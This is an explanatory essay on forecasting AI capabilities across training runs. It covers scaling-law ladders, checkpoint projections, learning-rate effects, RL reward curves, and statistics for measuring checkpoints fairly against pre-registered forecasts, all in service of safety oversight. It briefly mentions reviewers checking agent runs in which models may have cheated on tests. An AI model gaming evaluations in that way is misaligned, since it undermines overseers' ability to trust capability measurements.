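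The other side points to cases that better scoring doesn't fix. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work by Zhao and colleagues on improvements that remain "stubbornly emergent", and Schaeffer and colleagues cite a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities become predictable only after the loss falls below a certain level. If Du and colleagues are right, models with a loss above that level provide little or no information about how those abilities develop below it, however carefully the models are scored.

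Both sides are probably right about some tasks, and a developer doesn't need to settle the dispute. It can forecast a smoother measure, such as success at each step, and convert that into the chance of completing the whole task. It should also keep the all-or-nothing score, because an attacker may do great harm by completing all 20 steps of a task but achieve nothing by completing 19. If even the smoother measure stays flat across the ladder of smaller models, the forecast should have a very wide range.

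### Borrowing data from finished models

The ladder studies stop at the end of pretraining, and Krajewski and colleagues caution that later training can change the scores. A developer could put its ladder models through a small version of the planned RL stage, but these models may be too weak to learn much from it. The developer could also look at how finished models from many companies have improved over time.

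*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict a model's test score. Some predicted the score directly from the model's release date or training computation. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure was either the main pattern shared by scores on many benchmarks or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

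The forecasting methods were tested on 38 public models by repeatedly fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method used the release date and the shared pattern, and had a typical error of about 8 points on the leading models. The next best used release date and Elo, with an error of 9.5 points, and predicting scores directly from computation gave an error of about 12. Release date may work well because it reflects better training methods as well as bigger runs. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and those reveal little about how accurate a forecast for next year would be.

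Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real software problems, Cybench tests them on hacking competition tasks, and RE-Bench tests them on machine-learning research, where a score of 1 matches human experts. The table compares the forecasts for January 2026 with the best scores at the end of 2025, as recorded in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* It also includes the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about 2025.

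| Test | Statistical forecast, simple tools | Statistical forecast, best tools | Median of 421 people | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

With the best tools, the forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, but it relied on results from people who hadn't tried hard to get the best performance from the models, and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from before models were trained to reason at length.

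They forecast that models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026. According to a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, Anthropic's best model in February scored 80.8%, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, so the forecast was almost exactly right. But the top score had hardly moved between December and February, and anyone extending that short trend would have missed the jump.

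On Cybench they expected 90% in December 2026, with a 95% chance that it would happen between April 2026 and April 2029. A table in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* shows that Mythos Preview had reached 100% by early April 2026. On RE-Bench they expected a score of 1 around December 2026, about a year later than it happened, and their range for that date covered almost eight years.

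These methods also predict the best model in the world on a given date, rather than one developer's next model. They are most useful as a check on the ladder's projections. A developer that projects a score far below the public trend for the date its model will be ready should be able to explain why.

### How well people have done

Developers can also ask people to forecast, since people can consider things that no fitted curve includes, such as a new RL method. The survey's median forecasts were good for most benchmarks, as the table shows, but missed by 20 points on Cybench. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

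The forecasters did less well on danger thresholds. The median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI thinks the estimate was low mainly because people underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts covering about 18 months and found that most underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about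 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd expected faster progress than most, but his forecast was still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a path between the old trend and the new one. He says he also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of 2 points, when on a test like this it can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

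The best-known forecast that overestimated progress is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a detailed story about AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming superhuman. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which published the story, estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the predicted top score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

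Two differences help reconcile these results. Most of the forecasts Todd scored were people's middle estimates, with faster and slower progress about equally likely. *AI 2027* described a single scenario set in the year its authors considered most likely, which was somewhat earlier than their middle estimates. Progress that matched those estimates exactly would therefore still have looked slow compared with the scenario. The grading also covered only 2025, while Todd could include most of 2026. By then, he writes, events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

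The 65% also depends on how the graders averaged. They averaged across categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. For time horizons, the result depended on which version of the forecast they used. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind it.

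Since then, the gap may have closed in one important respect. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If that is right, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI is speeding up AI research five months ahead of the story's schedule. A developer that slowed all its forecasts by a third after seeing the grading in February would probably have made them worse. It's safer to record the human forecast next to the statistical one and score both than to apply a standard correction.

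### What to write down before the run

A projection is only useful later if nobody can argue about what it meant. To return to the invented developer that projected 47% on its security tasks for the finished model, its record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | Security tasks, version 3, with the exact questions and scoring code |
| Elicitation | Named set of tools, 2 million tokens per task, one attempt, no extra training on similar tasks |
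| Model | Planned size, data and RL stage, and the point at which staff will test it |
| Fitted data | All 16 ladder runs, including the two left out of the fit, with the code and formulas |
| Distribution | 5% chance of a score below 38%, 25% below 43%, 50% below 47%, 75% below 51%, 95% below 57% |
| If the test changes | Rescore the old answers where possible, and otherwise mark the forecast as unresolved |
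| Authors | Names of the people who made it, with any separate human forecasts |
| Date | Fingerprint of the file, lodged with an outside auditor before training |

The version of the test matters because scores can change after publication and tests with similar names can be confused. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) records that the model's score on BrowseComp, a web research test, fell from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better check for cheating found nine more answers that shouldn't have counted. The changelog of *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) shows that Anthropic replaced "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified" throughout. Comparing a forecast for one with a score for the other might produce a residual that had nothing to do with the model.

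Elicitation can change a score far more, so the record has to list the tools the model used. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools, while the best public result with the same model was 62.2%.

Recording the fitted data, including the runs that the forecasters left out, lets others repeat the calculation and check whether anyone dropped awkward results to get a neater curve. Recording the full distribution shows how confident the forecasters were, and avoids the confusion between most likely and median outcomes that complicates the grading of *AI 2027*. Calculating that distribution and working out the expected scores at intermediate checkpoints are separate problems.

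A rule for changed tests is useful because tests often change. The forecasting survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question could not be answered.

To show that it made the forecast before training, the developer can publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. Nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash, so the developer can keep the forecast private and later reveal the file to prove that it hasn't changed. It should add some random characters to the file before calculating the hash, so that outsiders can't work out a short forecast by trying likely numbers. A developer could still submit hashes of ten different forecasts and reveal only the most accurate one, so whoever receives the hashes should number them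 and ask to see every file at the end.

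## Turning the projection into a path of checkpoints

The projections so far describe a finished model. To check a run halfway through, the developer needs a forecast for a half-trained model, and can't substitute the forecast for a finished model trained with half the computation.

One reason is that a model partway through pretraining is larger than the model a developer would normally train with the same amount of computation. The planned model in the previous section's example has 10 billion parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens. With half the computation, the developer would normally train a model with about 7 billion parameters on 141 billion tokens, and the invented formula gives it a loss of 0.715. Halfway through pretraining, the planned model has seen only 100 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 0.726. The developer can easily correct for this by putting the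 full model size and the tokens seen so far into the formula.

The *learning rate* is harder to deal with. It sets how much each training step changes the weights. A high rate gives fast progress, but the weights keep overshooting good values. Developers lower the rate towards the end so that the weights settle and the loss drops. One common plan, *warmup-stable-decay*, raises the rate over a short period at the start, holds it constant for most of the run, and lowers it over the last stretch. A scaling law fitted to finished models describes the loss after that final drop, which a checkpoint from the middle of the run hasn't had yet. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that such a law gives biased predictions for intermediate steps.

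*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that refine a whole passage instead of writing one token at a time, reports that lowering the learning rate reduces the loss by 2.45%. If the half-trained model above would improve by the same percentage, its loss before the rate is lowered is about 0.745. At that loss, it would score 63% on the four-option test from the previous section, compared with 66% for the smaller finished model.

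Real runs show gaps of a similar size. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, describes a training run of 25 trillion tokens in which the learning rate stayed constant until the 20-trillion mark. During that phase, the checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points lower, on average over 12 benchmarks, than versions made by averaging the weights of recent checkpoints. The gap had almost disappeared by the end of training. A 4-point error could use up the whole warning limit in the first section's example. Because the error makes the model look weaker than it is, it could also hide a model that was stronger than forecast.

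*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) nevertheless recommends using intermediate checkpoints to fit scaling laws, because the extra data help. That may well be right when fitting a curve to many checkpoints, but the check compares one checkpoint with one forecast, so a bias of a few points matters more.

### Finishing a copy

The developer can get around the problem by copying a checkpoint, lowering the copy's learning rate over a short period of extra training, and testing the result while the main run continues at the high rate.

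*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared the older cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls smoothly through the whole run, with a constant rate followed by a short drop. The final losses matched almost perfectly when the drop took the last 20% of the steps, and in one long run 5% was nearly enough. The copy should therefore perform much like a model whose run was planned from the start to end there, so the ladder's formula applies to it.

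Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, for a European project that builds open language models. To get a finished model at 200 billion tokens, for example, they started lowering the learning rate at 160 billion. They did this at eight intermediate points in runs of up to 300 billion tokens, and the stretches with a falling rate took about 79% of their computation. A developer that needs only a few copies would need much less computation for them. NVIDIA estimates that, for a run like its own, about four copies would take 16% of the pretraining computation.

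It would take less compute to test the unaltered checkpoint and add a fixed correction. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* supports this, since the gain of 2.45% stayed about the same even in runs with 3 and 10 billion parameters. But Ajroldi and colleagues, whose models predict the next token in the usual way, found that the gain was larger for bigger models and higher learning rates, tended to grow as training went on, and was smaller when each step used more data. The two studies used different kinds of model, which may explain the disagreement. If the gain grows with size, a correction measured on a series of small models will be too small for the large one, and the developer will underestimate the large model's capabilities.

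Averaging the weights of several checkpoints takes almost no compute, and *WSM* (2025) shows why it works. In a plain average of four consecutive checkpoints, the changes made between the first and second count for 75%, because three of the four checkpoints include them. The next set of changes counts for 50% and the last for 25%. Averaging therefore shrinks later changes more, much as a falling learning rate does. It isn't quite the same as training at a lower rate, because each training step depends on where the previous steps left the weights.

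Studies disagree on how well averaging replaces a real drop. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that averaging can match a model with a lowered learning rate at any point in training, while in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) it consistently did worse. In NVIDIA's results, averaging beat a real drop lasting about 500 billion tokens but not one lasting a trillion or more, which suggests that the length of the drop matters. NVIDIA also tried three lengths of averaging window at each checkpoint and kept the best score, which tends to inflate the result. For a fair check, the developer should choose the window before the run. It could then average at every checkpoint and run a real drop only at the few that matter most.

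### Predicting the whole loss curve

Instead of altering the checkpoint, the developer can forecast its loss with the learning rate still high. This takes a formula that includes the schedule. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) added a term for the falling rate to the usual scaling law, and Luo and colleagues improved on it with what they call the *multi-power law*:

*L*(*t*) = *L*₀ + *A*/(*S*(*t*) + *W*)ᵃ − *LD*(*t*)

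*LD*(*t*) = *B* · Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) · [1 − 1/(1 + *C* · *S*ₖ(*t*)/ηₖᵍ)ᵇ]

Here *L*(*t*) is the loss at step *t*, and ηₖ is the learning rate at step *k*. *S*(*t*) is the sum of the learning rates at every step since warmup, *W* is the sum over the warmup, and *S*ₖ(*t*) is the sum from step *k* onwards. The other letters are constants the forecaster fits.

The first two terms of *L*(*t*) are an ordinary scaling law, except that the sum of the learning rates replaces the amount of data. *LD*(*t*) is the extra fall in loss from lowering the learning rate. Each cut in the rate eventually lowers the loss by *B* times its size, but this reduction happens gradually. With *b* = 0.4, the value Luo and colleagues used in early experiments, 24% of the reduction has occurred when *C* · *S*ₖ(*t*)/ηₖᵍ reaches 1, 62% at 10 and 84% at 100. As long as the rate stays constant, *LD*(*t*) is zero, and the first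 two terms give the expected loss of an unaltered checkpoint.

Luo and colleagues fitted the law to three short runs, one with a constant learning rate, one with a cosine schedule and one with a single sudden cut. They then used it to predict the loss curves for other schedules, including some runs three times as long. For models with 25 to 400 million parameters, the average error was 0.004 to 0.005, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 for the 2024 law. The loss varied by about 0.001 between runs that differed only in random seed, so there isn't much left to improve. In the previous section's example, an error of 0.005 in the loss would change the projected score by about half a point.

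The law also worked for a model with a billion parameters, though it was less accurate for very long runs and high learning rates. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) describes a similar test on models of up to a billion parameters, using a different formula fitted under one schedule to predict results under another.

The main difficulty in using the multi-power law for a projection is that it has no term for model size. Luo and colleagues fitted it to runs with the same model size as the runs they predicted. A developer can't train its largest model under several schedules just to forecast how that model will train, so it has to take the shape of the curve from smaller models.

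### One curve for many sizes

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the shape does carry over. They rescaled each loss curve as

ℓ(*x*) = (*L*(*x*) − *E*) / (*L*(1) − *E*)

where *x* is the share of the run completed, *L*(1) is the final loss, and *E* is the loss that no amount of training removes. Every rescaled curve ends at 1. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or the contents of small images, and after rescaling, the curves for all sizes fell on top of one another. They call this *collapse*. When the learning rate fell to zero at the end, the rescaled curves of different models agreed more closely than the ordinary curves of one model trained with different random seeds.

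The ladder in the previous section shows why this can happen. Each model in it trained on 20 tokens per parameter and finished with about 1.8 times as much loss from limited data as from limited size. Halfway through a run, the loss from size is the same as at the end, but the loss from data is 23% higher. Ignoring the effect of the learning rate, the part of the loss above *E* is therefore about 15% higher halfway through than at the end, for a model with 250 million parameters or one with 10 billion.

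A developer can use this to turn a forecast of the final loss into a path of expected losses during training. It trains a small model with the planned schedule, then rescales that model's loss curve to end at the final loss projected for the large model. In the example, the projected final loss is 0.684 and *E* is 0.40, so the halfway loss should be 0.40 + 1.15 × 0.284, or about 0.73.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, showed that this also works for ordinary language models with roughly 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They got the best match by dividing each curve by its final loss, without subtracting *E*. Models of different sizes have to share the same shape of learning-rate schedule and the same number of tokens per parameter, and their weights have to effectively average over the same fraction of the training run. The curves for Meta's Llama 2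 models don't collapse onto a single curve, because Meta varied both the tokens per parameter and the averaging fraction between sizes.

Once the curves collapse, a departure from the shared shape can reveal a faulty run. In one run by Bergsma and colleagues, with 1.8 billion parameters, the smoothed loss rose only after 90% of training. When they compared the run with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model, they saw that it had started to drift at about 60%, when they restarted the job on different computing resources. They traced the drift to a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss, fixed the error, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The new run followed the curve closely.

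The rescaling requires the run's final loss, which isn't known partway through. Bergsma and colleagues mostly chose the value that made the 25–50% stretch of the run fit the smallest model's curve. This is good for spotting sudden faults, but if the loss has been 3% too high from the start, the fitted value will also be 3% too high and the curve will look normal. The developer should therefore also rescale with the final loss it projected before the run, which would reveal the error. It should also measure the loss on text kept out of training, because in some of the longer runs the larger models left the shared curve late in training after improving more on the training data than on unseen text.

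### Forecasts that use the run's own data

Fitting part of a run to a known curve also gives a new forecast of where the run will end. Bergsma and colleagues used such forecasts to choose between training settings after 10% to 30% of a run.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, forecast test scores in a similar way. They trained a small neural network on records of 144 public training runs, including the scores of successive checkpoints on 66 tasks. The network bases its forecast on the scores so far, the computation between them, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 tokens of unseen text. It produces a range as well as a middle estimate.

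Hu and colleagues gave the network the first 20% of each run that they had kept out of its training and asked it to forecast the rest. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for a logistic law, the kind of S-shaped curve that the ladder method uses to convert loss into a score. The logistic law did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. About 90% of the improvement came from using past scores and a more flexible model, and the rest came from the token probabilities. The network's ranges were also fairly well calibrated, as those meant to contain 80% of the later scores contained 77.6%.

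Some tasks remained hard to predict, and on BoolQ the average error was over 5 points. All the tasks were classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well for an advanced model carrying out long hacking tasks.

This kind of forecast cannot replace the projection fixed before the run, however accurate it becomes. The developer in the first section projected 31% for its halfway checkpoint and measured 43%. A forecast that started from the 43% would predict high scores for the rest of the run, and the later checkpoints would probably match it. The run would then seem to be on course, even though the model was more capable than the developer had planned its safeguards for. The new forecast is useful for estimating how soon the model will reach a danger threshold, but the developer should keep comparing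 each checkpoint with the original projection.

Forecasts can be fixed in advance even for fairly large runs. The Marin team registered a forecast final loss of 2.252 before it started training a model with 129 billion parameters, and the actual final loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

### The reinforcement learning stage

In the RL stage, developers usually track the *reward*, which for maths problems is often just the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

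*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

*R*₀ is the reward at the start, *A* is the ceiling the reward approaches, and *C* is the computation spent on RL. *C*ₘ is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the reward rises. Suppose *R*₀ is 30%, *A* is 60%, *B* is 2 and *C*ₘ is 10,000 hours on one AI chip. The reward is then 36% after 5,000 chip-hours, 45% after 10,000, 54% after 20,000 and 58% after 40,000.

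In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued the run to 100,000, and the later results closely followed the forecast. For a larger model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 chip-hours, and it matched the results up to 45,000. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by about 2 points either way. They measured the reward on 1,000 problems kept out of training but drawn from the same collection, so the forecasts didn't cover scores on unrelated tests.

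Early results may not show where the ceiling is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most RL runs stop well before the S-shaped curve levels off, and that some researchers use a simpler law, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both laws fitted the observed part of its runs almost perfectly. In the example above, the reward rises by 9 points with each of the first two doublings, from 36% to 45% to 54%, so the simpler law would predict 63% after 40,000 chip-hours and 72% after 80,000. The S-shaped curve predicts 58% and 60%. The paper's forecasts for maths problems and for the average of all tasks were reliable up to about twice the computation used for fitting, but its forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. When the two laws disagree, a developer concerned with safety should plan for the higher forecast.

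The curve has the same limitation as Hu and colleagues' neural network, because Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the early part of the run they were forecasting. They leave laws that cover pretraining, model size and RL data to future work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) is a step toward such laws. It finds that pretraining loss strongly predicts the score after a given amount of RL, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. This is compatible with Kaplan's comparison, in which models with the same loss had very different capabilities, because those models had gone through different RL, whereas this study compares models after the same amount. The finding strengthens the case for putting the ladder models through the planned RL recipe, provided they are strong enough to learn from it.

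### When the training changes partway through

All of these curves depend on the training recipe staying the same, but it often changes. NVIDIA switched to a mixture with more high-quality text after 80% of the training tokens and began lowering the learning rate at the same point. A jump in scores after that could come from either change. A copy finished at the halfway mark on the early mixture would miss the effect of the better data, so forecasters have to state in the projection which mixture the copies will use. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for such cases that treats the data change and the learning rate change as separate effects on the loss.

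Near the end, NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Super on passages of up to a million tokens. This slightly lowered its scores on maths benchmarks, so NVIDIA added a phase that alternated between long and short passages. A small dip at such a point doesn't indicate a fault if the developer has seen the same dip in a smaller model and included it in the projection.

In RL, letting the model write longer answers changes the curve. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with a limit of about 32,000 tokens improved more slowly at first than runs with a limit of 14,000, but reached a higher ceiling. Although they compared separate runs, a developer that raises the limit partway through a run should probably expect something similar. The scores might fall below the old projection for a while and later rise above it.

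Adding harder tasks during training causes a different problem. If the model solves 60% of its current tasks and 20% of an equal number of new, harder ones, the average reward falls to 40% although the model is no less able. The developer should therefore keep a fixed set of test tasks and track each type separately. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on maths and code together, performance on each followed its own smooth curve.

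### An example path

For each checkpoint, the finished projection should state what staff will test and what result to expect, as the table does for the invented developer. The table's losses come from the previous section's formula. Pretraining takes 90% of the planned computation, and the learning rate stays constant until just after the 75% checkpoint. Staff start each copy early enough that, once its learning rate has been lowered, it has seen as many tokens as the main model has at that checkpoint. They then give the copy a short, standard amount of RL so that it can attempt the security tasks.

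| Share of planned computation | Model for the security tasks | Loss of main model | Loss of copy, before RL | Security tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Copy with lowered rate and short RL | 0.784 | 0.770 | 20% |
| 50% | Copy with lowered rate and short RL | 0.735 | 0.719 | 31% |
| 75% | Copy with lowered rate and short RL | 0.711 | 0.694 | 40% |
| 90% (end of pretraining) | Copy with short RL | 0.684 | 0.684 | 44% |
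| 100% (end of RL) | Finished model | Not used | Not used | 47% |

The main model's losses are based on the assumption that lowering the learning rate would remove 1.8% of the loss at the first checkpoint and 2.4% at the third. If staff compared the main model's loss at 75% with the forecast for the copy, it would be 0.017 higher than the forecast even in a healthy run. They should also expect the main model's loss to fall from 0.711 to 0.684 over the next 15% of the computation, more than it fell over the previous 25%, because that is when its own learning rate comes down.

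## Measuring a checkpoint fairly

When the developer in the first section measured 43% at the halfway point instead of the projected 31%, the gap could have come from the model or from the test. To rule out the test as far as possible, staff have to measure each checkpoint under the conditions they assumed in the projection, with the same tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts, token budget and marking method.

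If a model solves a task 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so changing the number of attempts can affect the score more than any real difference between checkpoints. If the token budget is too small, unfinished work is scored as failure. How the work is marked matters just as much. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code it examined from recent AI agents, even though that code had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

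METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that starts with a small set of practice tasks. Staff use these to choose the software that gives the model tools and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, with limits on tokens and time. Because the two sets are separate, staff can't fit the tools to the test tasks. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was large enough, and several people review any run in which the model may have cheated.

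METR chooses tools to suit each model, which gives every model a fair chance but would distort the residual. But if staff keep the old tools, they will underrate a model that can use better ones. The developer therefore needs two scores. It should calculate the residual from a *matched score*, which uses the tools named in the projection, and check the danger threshold against a *best-effort score*, which uses whatever tools work best. Suppose the halfway checkpoint scores 32% with the old tools, close to the projection, and 45% with new ones. The forecast was good, but the model may still reach the danger threshold before the safeguards are ready.

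### Testing a model that can't follow instructions

A model still in pretraining only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that a benchmark might not be informative for an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

One way round this is a *few-shot prompt*. Staff put perhaps five solved questions before the one they want answered, all in the same layout, and the model continues the pattern. This takes little compute and doesn't change the weights, so it suits frequent tests. But the score depends on which examples staff choose and how they arrange them. Early checkpoints may also be worse at picking up the pattern. If so, some of the rise in scores between checkpoints comes from following the layout better rather than from greater knowledge.

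Few-shot scores will usually understate what the model could do as an agent, since a handful of examples can't teach it to use tools over hundreds of steps. They can also overstate it if the examples supply something the model lacked. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that barely fails at every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from material in its prompt.

The alternative is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint for a short, standard period on example instructions and answers, or to give it a short RL stage, as the invented developer does for its security tasks. The copy can then attempt long tasks with tools. But the score will be too high if the training examples resemble the test, and too low if the training is too short.

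Even a little fine-tuning can change more than staff intend. METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on small datasets that taught them to obey instructions about how to write out their reasoning. On a different set of tasks, the average rate at which they obeyed such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. A developer should therefore choose the fine-tuning data and settings before the run and use the same ones on the ladder models. It can also fine-tune one small model several times with different random seeds to see how much the score varies.

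### Chance in the choice of tasks

Suppose a test has *n* tasks and the model solves each with probability *p*. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is *p*, and so is the average of the squared results, because squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so for one task it is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*).

If the tasks are independent, their variances add up, and the number of tasks solved has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get a score divides the variance by *n*². The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of what remains:

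standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a checkpoint's true success rate is 40%, the standard error of its score on 400 tasks is √(0.4 × 0.6/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. About 95% of scores would fall within 4.8 points of the true rate. Halving the standard error would take 1,600 tasks.

The hypothetical developer forecasts a score of 40% for its third checkpoint and investigates any miss of more than 4 points. With 400 independent tasks, chance alone would cause a miss that large about one time in ten if the forecast were perfect.

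Tasks are often related, though. If five of them involve breaking into the same program, a model that understands the program may solve all five. For groups of *m* tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 80 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 400 tasks give about as much information as 133 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.4 to 4.2 points. When the groups are the same size, staff can get the corrected error without estimating ρ. They calculate the average score in each group, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of groups.

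Running each task several times helps, but how much depends on what the developer wants to know. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a test of 400 independent tasks follows this pattern, with a 50% success rate on the mixed third. The standard errors would be:

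| Question | One run per task | Six runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do on tasks of this kind? | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| How well does it do on these 400 tasks? | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |

Extra runs can't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks, so they hardly improve an estimate of how a checkpoint would do on similar tasks in general. The smaller errors, which leave out the choice of tasks, apply when comparing two checkpoints on the same tasks, because both were tested on the same selection. Much the same is true of a residual if the projection came from ladder models tested on those tasks.

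Neither error accounts for the difference between the test and the real world. As Barnett and Thiergart note, a model that correctly answers 60% of a set of security questions should do about as well on more questions from the same source, but real attacks don't come from that source.

### Movement between neighbouring checkpoints

A checkpoint's score also varies because the model keeps changing during training. While the learning rate is high, each batch of training data can shift the weights enough that the model loses the ability to do a task at one checkpoint and regains it at the next. Adding tasks of the same kind won't remove this variation if scores on many of them rise and fall together.

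*Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al., 2025) defines a benchmark's *signal* as how well it distinguishes better models from worse ones, and its *noise* as how much the score varies between nearby training steps. In its study of 30 benchmarks and 375 open models, scaling laws gave more accurate forecasts on benchmarks with less noise. Averaging the results of several checkpoints also made comparisons more reliable.

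The developer can measure random variation from testing separately from random variation in the model between checkpoints. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across repeated tests of one checkpoint, and 2 points across single tests of neighbouring checkpoints, then changes in the model account for a standard deviation of about √(2² − 1²), or 1.7 points.

Averaging the scores of four checkpoints would roughly halve that 1.7 points if the movements were independent, but neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so the reduction will often be smaller. (Averaging the weights instead would produce a new model.) Averaging scores helps most while the learning rate is high and the score is changing slowly. It doesn't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks, because every checkpoint is tested on the same ones.

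Averaging checkpoints also introduces a delay. If staff average five checkpoints from 46% to 50% of the run, the result describes the model at about 48%. The invented developer's projected score is about 0.9 points lower at 48% than at 50%, so staff should compare the average with the projection for 48%. A sudden jump is a more serious problem, because a 10-point gain at the last of the five checkpoints would raise the average by only 2 points. Staff should also look at the individual scores, and a developer worried about a dangerous ability should investigate a jump without waiting for an average.

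### When to test

The first safety policies set testing intervals in effective compute. Anthropic's September 2023 policy required a test after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's December 2023 policy required one after every increase of more than twofold. Google DeepMind's May 2024 policy aimed for a test after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval to catch improvements in fine-tuning.

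All three companies have since revised their policies, so these numbers are not a guide to current rules. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the factor of four but lengthened the three months to six. Its latest version took effect in July 2026, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of its thresholds, which concerns the speed of progress. Anthropic reaches this threshold when capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI could plausibly be the reason. At that rate, any interval set in months would allow twice as much progress between tests.

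Multiples of compute leave long gaps late in a run, because the whole second half is only one doubling. Counting back from the end, a twofold rule would put tests at 25%, 50% and 100% of the computation. A fourfold rule would have no test between 25% and the end, and a sixfold rule none after 17%. The invented model crossed its danger threshold somewhere between 50% and 75%. (The companies counted from the last model they had tested, so the real positions would differ.)

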